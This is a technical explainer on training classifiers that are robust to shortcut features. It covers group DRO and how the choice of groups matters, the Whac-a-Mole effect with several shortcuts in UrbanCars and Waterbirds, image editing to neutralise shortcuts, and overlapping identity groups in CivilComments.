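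The evidence that reweighting by $S$ hurts is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The difference between 0.705 and 0.694 is less than half the standard deviation between runs. Each value of $S$ already accounts for half of the training examples, so resampling by $S$ doesn't change their proportions, and any loss compared with ERM must come from the training procedure. Alloula and colleagues also tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, which gives ERM an advantage.

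On the digits, grouping by $S$ lowered CFair's AUC by up to 0.14. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) With this grouping, the adversarial loss penalises traces of the digit's colour in the features but not traces of the background, which is the shortcut.

For the two methods that change the model, grouping by $A$ alone generally worked best, and it raised DomainInd's AUC on the X-rays by 0.07. Reweighting by $A$ alone did not help, because $A$ matches $Y$ in 87.5% of the examples in both groups. As in the Waterbirds example, the two families need different groupings of the same data.

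### What group weights cannot change

Grouping by $S$ fails because group weights cannot change the proportions inside a group, which is also why grouping the bird photographs by time of day fails. Whatever weights the two values of $S$ receive, $A$ matches $Y$ in 80% to 95% of the weighted data, rather than the 50% needed for balance.

Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping can come to balanced data with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $U$ be the balanced distribution, with probability $1/8$ in each of the eight cells, and let $Q$ be the weighted training distribution. Then

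$$D(U\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{Q_j}.$$

Before any reweighting, the two cells with $S=0$ in which $A$ matches $Y$ each have probability $0.95/4 = 0.2375$, and the two in which it does not have $0.05/4 = 0.0125$. With $S=1$ the corresponding probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. Multiplying each by eight gives 1.9, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.4, and since every value occurs twice,

$$D(U\,\|\,Q) = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln 1.9 + \ln 0.1 + \ln 1.6 + \ln 0.4\right) \approx 0.527.$$

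For any partition, this divergence splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$D(U\,\|\,Q) = D(u\,\|\,w) + \sum_g u_g\, D(U_g\,\|\,Q_g).$$

Here $u_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the balanced data, $w_g$ is its share of the weight, and $U_g$ and $Q_g$ are the distributions inside the group. Setting $w_g = u_g$ makes the between-group term zero. The weights don't affect the within-group terms, so their sum is the lowest divergence the partition allows.

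For the partition by $S$, the between-group term is zero from the start. The divergence is 0.830 inside $S=0$ and 0.223 inside $S=1$, which average to the original 0.527. The divergence also stays at 0.527 when the data is partitioned by $A$, by $Y$, by $(S,Y)$ or at random. With $(Y,S,A)$, each group is a single cell and has no within-group divergence, so the total can fall to 0.

The partition by $(A,Y)$ lies in between. Giving each of its four groups a quarter of the weight makes $A$ match $Y$ in half the data. But examples with $S=0$ make up 54% of the groups where $A$ matches $Y$ and 20% of the groups where it does not. The four distinct cell probabilities become 0.136, 0.05, 0.114 and 0.2, which gives a divergence of 0.113.

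Alloula and colleagues attribute this remainder to a new correlation between $S$ and $Y$, but the cell probabilities show that $S$ and $Y$ are still independent after the reweighting. The direction of the remaining shortcut depends on $S$. $A$ matches $Y$ in 73% of the weighted examples with $S=0$ and 36% of those with $S=1$. A model that followed $A$ when $S=0$ and did the opposite when $S=1$ would be right for 67% of the weighted data. This rule is harder to learn than the original one, and the small difference between $(A,Y)$ and $(Y,S,A)$ in the results is consistent with that.

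The notation in Alloula and colleagues' definition also doesn't match their printed values. They define their measure as the divergence of the reweighted distribution from the balanced one, $D(Q\,\|\,U)$, which would be 0.344 before reweighting and 0.098 for $(A,Y)$. The values they print, 0.527 and 0.113, are those of $D(U\,\|\,Q)$. The three groupings rank the same either way. The inequality they use to connect divergence with test error also holds in both orders, but it is too loose to be informative here. At a divergence of 0.527, it allows the error rate to rise by 51 percentage points, which is more than the 50% error rate of guessing.

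Across the groupings, a lower attainable divergence went with a higher AUC on the balanced test data. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.73 to 0.97, depending on the dataset and on whether the method was group DRO or resampling. Most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlations mainly reflect the difference between groupings that separate matching from mismatching examples and groupings that do not. The same pattern appeared on the digits when Alloula and colleagues weakened the shortcut so that $A$ matched $Y$ in 77.5% of examples, and again when they cut the dataset from 60,000 images to 7,000.

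A developer could seldom do this calculation in advance, because it requires knowing the proportions of all eight cells both in training and in use, and it assumes that nothing else changes between the two. It is useful in practice for checking a proposed grouping. If the suspected shortcut is about as reliable inside each group as in the whole dataset, reweighting those groups will not remove it.

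The calculation also leaves out the number of examples in each cell, which matters when developers use groups to choose among trained models. Alloula and colleagues tested this with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the mistakes of a first model and needs group labels only for validation. On the online comments, choosing the final model by its results on the $(A,Y)$ groups gave an AUC of 0.831, against 0.786 for the $S$ groups and 0.805 for ERM. On the X-rays, $(A,Y)$ and $S$ both gave 0.791, while $(Y,S,A)$, the ideal partition for reweighting, gave 0.682, below ERM's 0.740. The X-ray dataset has only 3,225 images, so a cell with 1.25% of the data has at most about 40 across training and validation, and the validation share is too small to estimate accuracy reliably.

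### Finer groups and wrong group labels

Dividing the groups further did no harm in these experiments. Splitting each $(A,Y)$ group at random into two barely changed the worst accuracy across $S$, from 0.779 to 0.778. Splitting the $(S,Y)$ groups made equally little difference. Random halves have the same composition as the original group, so the attainable divergence stays the same. Alloula and colleagues also tried meaningful subdivisions on the online comments, such as separating mentions of men from mentions of other genders, and found no significant change for either reweighting method.

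They conclude that finer groups are unlikely to hurt and may help a developer who is unsure which attribute is responsible. Their evidence covers at most eight groups, none of them empty. The conclusion may not hold for dozens of groups, because crossing many attributes leaves some groups empty and group DRO needs more sampling as the number of groups grows.

Resampling also helped when some of the group labels were wrong. Alloula and colleagues replaced the $(A,Y)$ group labels of some examples with labels drawn at random in the training proportions. Resampling by these noisy labels produces a mixture of balanced data and the original training data. $A$ matches $Y$ in 54% of the resampled examples with 10% noise and in 69% with 50% noise, still well below the original 87.5%. Consistent with this, performance began to decline when the noise exceeded 10%, but even at 50% the worst accuracy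 across $S$ was 0.741, between ERM's 0.705 and the 0.779 obtained with correct labels.

The methods that change the model tolerated noise in the $A$ labels less well. DomainInd was sensitive even to low levels of noise, and both DomainInd and CFair often did worse than ERM at every noise level. The experiment covered only random label errors, not systematic ones such as those of an annotator who misses pacemakers mostly in blurred images.

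### Changing the weights inside a group

Zhou, Ma and colleagues had earlier identified the same weakness of group DRO and proposed a remedy in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021). They call a partition imperfect if no weighting of its groups reproduces the balanced data. In their simplest example, two groups each contain equal numbers of examples with $A=0$ and $A=1$. In the first group, the label is 0 for half of the examples with $A=0$ and none of those with $A=1$. In the second, it is 0 for all of the examples with $A=0$ and half of those with $A=1$. The label 0 is therefore 50 percentage points more common with $A=0$ than with $A=1$ in both groups and in any weighted mixture of them.

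For a test on real photographs, Zhou and colleagues divided the CelebA training set into two groups. One contained all 1,387 blond men, an equal number of dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. The other contained everyone else. Blond men would make up only 2.7% of the weighted data even if group DRO gave all its weight to their group. Grouping the photographs by both gender and hair colour would allow 25%.

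They built a similarly awkward partition of MultiNLI. A third dataset consisted of about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, where the shortcut is the writer's dialect. Its imperfect partition was one that a developer might well choose. It grouped the tweets by which of four dialect categories a classifier had assigned, without also dividing them by label.

Their method, group-conditional DRO, weights examples as well as groups. Within each group it sorts the examples by loss and gives extra weight to a fraction with the highest losses. The fraction is

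$$\beta\,\frac{N-n_g}{N-\beta n_g},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set, $n_g$ the size of the group and $\beta$ a setting between 0 and 1. The formula gives larger groups a smaller fraction. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the CelebA experiment, it selects about 3.4% of the larger group and 7.1% of the group with the blond men. That 7.1% is more than 3,600 photographs, enough to include every blond man if the model finds them hardest. The method repeats the sorting after each pass through the data, or sooner if worst-group accuracy on validation data drops.

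The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, always measured on the groups defined by each combination of shortcut and label. The group DRO figures are for the algorithm Sagawa and colleagues used.

| Training | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.1 | 70.8 | 34.3 |
| Group DRO, shortcut crossed with label | 86.1 | 77.9 | 56.0 |
| Group DRO, imperfect partition | 42.9 | 69.7 | 35.2 |
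| Group-conditional DRO, imperfect partition | 82.9 | 75.3 | 48.4 |

With the imperfect partitions, group DRO lost nearly all of its advantage over ERM, and group-conditional DRO recovered most of it. The recovery came with lower average accuracy than ERM's, 89.3% against 95.9% on CelebA and 72.0% against 79.7% on the tweets. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tweets with an automatic clustering algorithm, worst-group accuracy was 45.1% for group-conditional DRO and 32.8% for group DRO.

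The method still requires knowing the shortcut, because Zhou and colleagues chose among trained models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with the correct groups. It also uses high loss to identify the examples that contradict the shortcut. Mislabelled examples have high losses too, so noisy labels can cause the same problem inside each group that they cause for group DRO.

Even when the partition is correct, a few dozen examples may not represent their group well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend group DRO to address this. They train the model to do well on any mixture of the groups, even when the examples in each group shift by a limited distance in the network's feature space while keeping their labels. The permitted distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, like the size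 adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used, so it is largest for small groups such as waterbirds on land. Group-conditional DRO can only reweight existing photographs, whereas this method also prepares the model for birds that look somewhat different.

### Five groupings of patient messages

In *STaR-DRO* (April 2026), Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues compared groupings on a task without a designated shortcut. They fine-tuned language models to annotate messages between patients and clinicians. For each relevant passage, the model must give one of nine codes (such as the code for shared decisions), one of 38 more specific sub-codes, and the words that support them. Some categories are very rare; one sub-code has only two annotations.

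STaR-DRO is a more cautious form of group DRO. It tracks a running average of each group's loss, so that one unusual batch has little influence, and its update can reduce a group's weight $q_g$ to exactly zero. It then converts the weights into multipliers for the training loss:

$$m_g = 1 + (U-1)\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{G q_g - 1}{G-1}\right)\right]^{\gamma},$$

where $G$ is the number of groups, $U$ is the largest multiplier allowed and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the multiplier rises. A group with an equal share of the weight, $1/G$, or less keeps a multiplier of 1. With nine groups, $U=15$ and $\gamma=0.75$, a group holding 24.5% of the weight gets a multiplier of about 4.4.

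The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. F1, scored here out of 100, combines the share of the model's annotations that are correct with the share of all correct annotations that it finds.

| Training and grouping | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no groups | 78.85 | 64.90 |
| Standard group DRO | 76.74 | 63.55 |
| STaR-DRO by code | 79.98 | 66.03 |
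| STaR-DRO by sub-code | 79.14 | 66.12 |
| STaR-DRO by code and sub-code | 79.20 | 65.43 |
| STaR-DRO by number of annotations | 79.21 | 65.53 |
| STaR-DRO by all three | 78.82 | 65.38 |

Scores across the five groupings span 1.2 points on codes and 0.7 on sub-codes, and the finest grouping does no better than ordinary fine-tuning on codes. Fodeh and colleagues take the narrow spread as a sign that the method does not depend on a finely tuned grouping. They give no error bars, but noise alone may be as large as the whole spread on sub-codes. They describe each sub-code as valid under a single code, which would make grouping by sub-code the same partition as grouping by code and sub-code, yet the two scores differ by 0.7 points on sub-codes.

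Bounding the multipliers may explain part of this stability, since it limits how much a poorly chosen group can distort the training loss. When Fodeh and colleagues removed the conversion into bounded multipliers, code F1 fell from 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning to about half a point below it.

These results are compatible with the large differences Alloula and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. The patient-message study took its training and test messages from the same health system and calculated F1 over all the test messages together. A grouping could therefore score well on this test without reducing the model's reliance on a shortcut.

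## Several shortcuts in the same images

If the data contain one shortcut, crossing it with the label gives a usable partition. Photographs often contain several, and separating them all from the useful pattern requires crossing them with each other and with the label. With $k$ yes-or-no attributes and two labels, this gives $2^{k+1}$ groups, which is four for one attribute, eight for two and 32 for four.

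The rarest groups run out of examples first. Suppose the Waterbirds photographs also differed in another attribute, unrelated to the background, whose rarer value appeared in 10% of them. Only about six of the 56 waterbirds on land would have that value, and with one more such attribute, fewer than one image would be expected to have both rare values. An empty group has no training loss to reweight and no images to resample.

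A developer can avoid empty groups by defining groups from the label and only one shortcut, but then the weights don't control for the other shortcuts. In experiments with two shortcuts, the model could make more mistakes than before reweighting on images where the ignored shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). The backgrounds and objects are also either urban (an alley, a stop sign) or country (a forest road, a cow). In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of the images. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background.

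Both shortcuts therefore match in 90.25% of the images. Only the background is mismatched in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. With 4,000 training images of each kind of car, that 0.25% is just ten urban cars and ten country cars.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects these two tiny groups, so Li and colleagues added three measures. Each is a change from the model's accuracy on test images weighted to match the training proportions. The background gap is the change on images where only the background is mismatched, the object gap is for images where only the object is mismatched, and the combined gap is for images where both are. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points.

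| Training | Shortcut labels | Accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none in training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Balancing by discarding data | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
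| Balancing by discarding data | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balancing by discarding data | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| DFR | background | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | object | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| DFR | both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Group DRO with background labels closed most of the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. Accuracy on images where only the object was mismatched fell from about 86% to 69%. With object labels instead, the background gap doubled. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-a-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

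Handling one shortcut still helped with the hardest images, as the combined gap is smaller than ERM's in every row. A developer who tracked only worst-group accuracy would have seen this improvement and missed the damage elsewhere.

Labels for both shortcuts prevented the damage, because the eight crossed groups let the weights control for the background and the object together. But the smallest groups contain only ten images each, so balancing by discarding data keeps just 80 of the 8,000 training images, which explains why that method's overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

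### Why removing one shortcut can cause new errors

Alavi explains the Whac-a-Mole effect with a simplified model. Each input has a core feature, such as the car itself, and several shortcuts. Every feature points to the correct label with some fixed probability $p$ greater than one half, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The strength of a feature is

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

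A feature with a strength of 1 is right about 73% of the time, one with a strength of 1.5 about 82%, and one with a strength of 2 about 88%.

With unlimited data, logistic regression adds the strengths of the features that point to one label and subtracts those that point to the other. Consider a group of images in which the core points to the correct label and some of the shortcuts do not. The margin of the group is

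$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j\ \text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{reversed}} s_j,$$

where aligned shortcuts point to the correct label and reversed ones to the wrong label. The model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is positive.

Alavi's theorem describes what happens when a developer edits the training images to neutralise some of the shortcuts. For example, the developer could replace every background with one chosen by a coin toss. The background then carries no information about the label, so logistic regression gives it a weight of zero and it drops out of both sums. The weights of the other features stay the same.

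Take a core of strength 1 and two shortcuts, A and B, of strengths 1.5 and 2. These are the margins:

| Reversed shortcuts | No edits | B neutralised | A and B neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A and B | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only A is reversed, the core and B together outweigh it. Neutralising B lowers the margin from 1.5 to −0.5, so the model now gets this group wrong. The margin of the worst group rises from −2.5 to −0.5, but the model still gets that group wrong too. Neutralising B alone therefore improves the worst margin but adds one misclassified group and corrects none.

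In general, neutralising a shortcut makes the model wrong on a group it previously got right when the shortcut was aligned in that group and at least as strong as the group's margin. The worst group is always the one in which every remaining shortcut is reversed, and its margin rises with each shortcut the developer neutralises.

In the logistic model, the weight on A does not change. The extra errors appear because B had happened to compensate for A in some images. This explanation differs from the usual description of the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which the model comes to rely more on the other shortcut.

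By the same rule, a developer can stop once the core is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, because the model then gets every group right. If the core in the example had a strength of 1.6, neutralising B would be enough, since A's strength is only 1.5. Zheng and Makar (2022) likewise propose identifying which of many possible shortcuts matter before training a model to be robust to them, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*.

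Alavi tested the rule by fitting logistic regression to simulated data. With 100,000 examples, the rule was wrong for 0.39% of 7,680 groups, all with margins close to zero. The side effects were much weaker when only half of the inputs were edited copies. The neutralised shortcuts then kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### From edited images to group weights

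The theorem is about edited images, but the same rule holds for ideal group weights. The derivation below uses only the logistic model's assumptions.

Let shortcut $j$ agree with the label with probability $\rho_j$. Give each training example the weight

$$w_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2\rho_j} & \text{if the shortcut agrees with the label,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2(1-\rho_j)} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

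For a shortcut that agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the weights are about 0.53 for those examples and 10 for the rest. Each group then makes up half of the weighted data ($0.95 \times 0.53 \approx 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$), so the shortcut agrees with the label no more often than chance. Because the features are independent given the label, the weights don't change the proportions of the other features.

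Random edits to the same shortcut produce exactly this distribution. The weighted data and the edited data therefore have the same expected logistic loss, and the same model minimises it. To neutralise several shortcuts, a developer would multiply their weights together, which gives every group in the crossed partition an equal share. In this idealised setting, group weights also follow the additive rule, including its Whac-a-Mole effect.

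With finite data, the equivalence fails in the rarest groups. An UrbanCars image with both shortcuts reversed gets a weight of $10 \times 10 = 100$, so the 20 images of this kind make up a quarter of the total weight.

A large network can memorise those 20 images, which brings their loss close to zero, so the weights no longer have an effect. With four such shortcuts, an image with all of them reversed would need a weight of 10,000, and most training sets would contain no such image. Editing images can create the missing combinations, which reweighting can't do because it only changes how much existing examples count. Group DRO sets its weights according to the losses, so it may not produce the equal shares that the derivation assumes.

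### Four shortcuts and empty groups

Alavi tested this situation with 8,000 small photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has four artificial shortcuts: a black or white patch in the corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. The expected number of images in which all four disagree with the label is $8{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05$. The expected number in which a particular three disagree and the fourth agrees is slightly less than one.

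Suppose the groups with three or four reversed shortcuts were empty and the other 22 of the 32 groups had equal weights. A rule that followed the majority of the shortcuts and guessed on ties would be right for 73% of the weighted data. A model that used only the animal would also reach about 73%, because small pictures of cats and dogs are hard to tell apart. Equal weights would therefore do little to make the model use the animal instead of the shortcuts.

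The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent for this experiment and for two easier ones with two shortcuts each.

| Training | Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 66.5 | 20.0 |
| Group DRO | 34.4 | 85.6 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 43.6 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| Exact edits | 71.3 | 98.2 | 94.1 |

On the cats and dogs, group DRO's result varied between 0.8% and 50.1% across runs. DFR had an advantage over group DRO because Alavi randomly redrew the shortcuts on DFR's validation images to fill the empty groups. DFR still did poorly because the ERM network, trained from scratch, had learned almost nothing about the animals. Retraining only the last layer on edited images did even worse, at 19.0%.

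The edits came from a system called PEEL. It tries a list of possible edits, keeps those that change the model's prediction scores more than harmless edits do, and checks a sample to make sure the labels are still correct. It then retrains the whole network on edited images. PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run, and its score of 71.3% is close to what a model can reach using the animals alone. However, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99.2% to 73.4%.

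This comparison favors PEEL, which could redraw each shortcut perfectly and so generate unlimited images of the combinations missing from the training set. Its lead over group DRO mainly measures the value of those extra images.

Neutralising only some of the shortcuts barely helped the worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one shortcut neutralised, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The additive rule predicts this pattern because the core was weaker than any single shortcut. The rule also correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy.

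Neutralising another shortcut was predicted not to affect groups whose reversed shortcuts had all been neutralised already, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. In some of their images the animal was hard to recognise, and the remaining aligned shortcuts had been producing the correct answer.

### Two shortcuts on photographs of birds

To test on larger photographs, Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds-style images. In the training set, the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of images, and the watermark matches it in 90%. The table gives percentage accuracy on each kind of test image.

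| Neutralised by edits | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Neutralising the background reduced performance by 3.8 points on images with a reversed watermark, and neutralising the watermark reduced it by 5.7 points on images with a reversed background. Both drops are far smaller than those in UrbanCars, and both disappeared when the edits neutralised the two shortcuts together.

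The experiment supports the direction of the theory's predictions but not their size. With the average strengths measured in the ERM network, the rule predicts that every group keeps a positive margin, so no group as a whole should fail. The losses came from individual images with small margins.

After training with edited backgrounds, the network also relied more on the remaining shortcut, the watermark, whose average effect on the prediction score rose from 2.6 to 3.3. The logistic model does not predict this increase. Conversely, *MiMu* (2025) found that adding a watermark shortcut to training images that already had a background shortcut reduced the model's reliance on the background. The Whac-a-Mole effect in real networks may therefore come from both lost support and a shift in what the model learns.

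On UrbanCars, group DRO with all eight groups narrowed all three gaps, and its worst-group accuracy was four times ERM's. Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the examples an earlier model misclassified, nearly closed the background gap but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. Crossed groups are thus still useful with two shortcuts, as long as the rarest groups contain at least a few images and the network starts with good features. Alavi did not tune any of the methods extensively, so small differences between them mean little.

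### Where the edits come from

A developer who edits the images doesn't need a group label for each one, but does need a way to change each shortcut without changing the class label.

Li and colleagues proposed one such method, Last Layer Ensemble. It uses one set of shared features but trains a separate final layer for each type of edit, because one edit can make another shortcut more prominent. Another classifier estimates which type of edit a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the background, object and combined gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an overall accuracy of 96.7%. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, object that the method requires developers to know all the shortcuts in advance, which they rarely do.

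Editing images to counter one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another, a Whac-a-Mole effect. Li and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet use a watermark to recognise cartons, since many of its carton photographs carry one. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ERM model and by 36 points for a model trained with edits that changed textures. This is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the six-point difference corresponds to three images.

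An edit that damages the core is more harmful. Suppose the core is right 95% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.94. If a tenth of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird but keep the old label, the core is right in only 86% of the training data, and its strength falls to 1.82. A remaining shortcut of strength 2 would outweigh it. When Alavi neutralised only the background in the watermark experiment, letting 5% of the edits swap the bird in this way reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts neutralised, the same error rate reduced it only from 98.2% to 96.8%.

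Generative models can edit ordinary photographs, which do not come in separate layers. In a pilot test, one image editor redrew the main object in at least three quarters of its edits, and the model meant to check the results accepted many of these. Alavi then protected the object with a mask, and damage to it became rare. However, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background category, and none of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark.

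With these generated edits, worst-group accuracy was 78.9% on the birds with watermarks and 72.0% on UrbanCars, better than ERM but below group DRO's 85.6% and 80.5%. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, it was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ERM and 87.6% for group DRO. Changing a person's apparent gender without altering the hair is much harder than replacing a bird's background.

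## Comments that belong to several groups at once

Each UrbanCars image has one background and one side object, so it belongs to exactly one group when groups are defined by combining the two. An online comment can belong to several groups, because it can mention women, Muslims and Black people in the same sentence, and a moderation model should work for comments about all of them. The CivilComments dataset in WILDS has overlapping groups of this kind. Koh and colleagues used about 448,000 comments on online articles, which crowd workers had labelled as toxic or non-toxic and marked for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers trained on such data tend to use these mentions as a shortcut, flagging harmless comments that mention certain identities.

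### Sixteen groups for testing, two or four for training

For testing, Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones. This gives 16 groups, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy across them. Without the split, a model could score equally well on two identities while flagging harmless comments that mention one and missing toxic comments that mention the other.

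The 16 groups overlap and also leave out many comments. The test set has 133,782 comments, but the group sizes add up to only 71,854, so at least 46% of the comments mention none of the eight identities.

The training methods in the comparison needed disjoint groups, so Koh and colleagues used much coarser ones. They began with two groups, toxic and non-toxic, because the ERM model did worse on toxic comments, which are a minority. Among non-toxic comments, a group DRO model trained on these groups was least accurate on those that mention Black people (72.2%). They therefore also tried four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black people. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

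| Training | Groups used in training | Average | Worst of 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal weights | label | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Equal weights | label and Black | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| CORAL | label and Black | 88.7 | 65.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | label and Black | 88.8 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | label and Black | 89.9 | 70.0 |

Group DRO succeeded on only one of the five WILDS evaluations described earlier, CivilComments. Nearly all of that success came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no identity labels and no adjustment of group weights during training.

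Adding the Black identity to the partition made little difference with group DRO, but it lowered worst-group accuracy by three points with equal weights. Fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, and equal weights raise their share to half. Koh and colleagues saw slight gains on the two groups of comments that mention Black people and losses elsewhere, for instance on non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. The two-group model was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians (69.2%), and the four-group partition puts most of these in the same group as most other toxic comments.

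CORAL, a relative of domain-adversarial training, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features. CORAL and invariant risk minimisation gave results close to those of equal weights alone because both also used equal weights, and tuning set each method's penalty to the smallest value available.

Koh and colleagues also crossed the label with all eight identities, which gives 512 disjoint groups. Group DRO performed about as well with these as with two or four groups. The groups are very uneven in size, since nearly half of the comments or more mention no identity and so fall into just two groups.

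### Weights that add up

Nothing prevents a developer from putting overlapping groups directly into the weighted loss. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. Collecting the terms for each example gives

$$\sum_{g} q_g \cdot \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i \;=\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_{g \text{ containing } i} \frac{q_g}{n_g}\Big)\,\ell_i .$$

An example's weight is the sum of $q_g/n_g$ over its groups. In a partition, the sum has one term, so each group's share of the total weight is exactly $q_g$. When groups overlap, a group's share also includes the weight its examples get from their other groups, so it can exceed $q_g$.

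In a set of 160 comments, 60 are only in group A, 60 are only in group B, and 40 are in both, so each group has 100. With equal group weights, a comment in only one group has a weight of 0.005 and a shared comment has 0.01, so each group's comments have 70% of the total weight. If A's group weight $q_A$ rises to 0.9 and B's group weight $q_B$ falls to 0.1, A's share rises to 94%, but B's share is still 46%, because the 40 shared comments keep 40% of the total weight whatever the two group weights are.

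Shared comments therefore limit how far the weights can favour one group over the other. Group DRO can also miss poor performance on the shared comments themselves. If a model got every shared comment wrong and all others right, the loss would rise equally in both groups, and group DRO would leave their relative weights unchanged. Koh and colleagues warn that models may do poorly on comments that mention several identities, and that their dataset has too few such comments to measure accuracy on them reliably.

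Comments that belong to no group get a weight of zero. If a developer trained only on the eight identity groups of CivilComments, nearly half of the data, or more, would not count toward the loss. Adding a group for the remaining comments, or one for all comments, would prevent this.

The worst-group objective is still well defined when groups overlap, because each group has a mean loss and one can take the largest. Minimising this largest loss is still equivalent to minimising the loss under the worst weighting of the groups. Group DRO can also still draw a group at random and then an example from it.

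### Two groups that need different predictors

A low worst-group loss does not give each group the best result available to it. In the example with 160 comments, suppose the 60 comments only in A are positive, all the others are negative, and the model must give every comment the same answer.

| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 40% | 100% |
| Always negative | 60% | 0% |
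| Toss a fair coin for each comment | 50% | 50% |
| Positive if in A, otherwise negative | 40% | 40% |
| Negative if in B, otherwise positive | 0% | 0% |

The best constant answer is "positive" for A and "negative" for B. Of the two, "always negative" does better on the worst-group objective, but it makes more errors on A than necessary.

If the model may also answer at random, with probability $p$ of saying "positive", its error rate is $0.6 - 0.2p$ in A and $p$ in B. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Compared with always answering "negative", this raises B's error from 0 to 50% and lowers A's by only ten points, from 60% to 50%. Minimax regret, which subtracts the best achievable error from each group's error, gives a milder compromise at $p = 1/6$, but each group's error is still about 17 points higher than with its own best constant answer.

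The last rule in the table makes no errors because it uses group membership and gives precedence to the right group in the overlap. The rule in the row above it uses the opposite precedence and gets all 40 shared comments wrong.

### Multi-group learning

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, turned this idea into a general goal. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a collection of groups, which may overlap, and $\mathcal{H}$ a class of benchmark predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Write $L(f \mid g)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new examples from group $g$. A multi-group learner must find one predictor $f$ such that

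$$L(f \mid g) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

The minimum is taken separately for each group, so each group has its own benchmark loss. A group with noisy labels can dominate group DRO, but here its benchmark loss is high, and the learner only has to come close to it.

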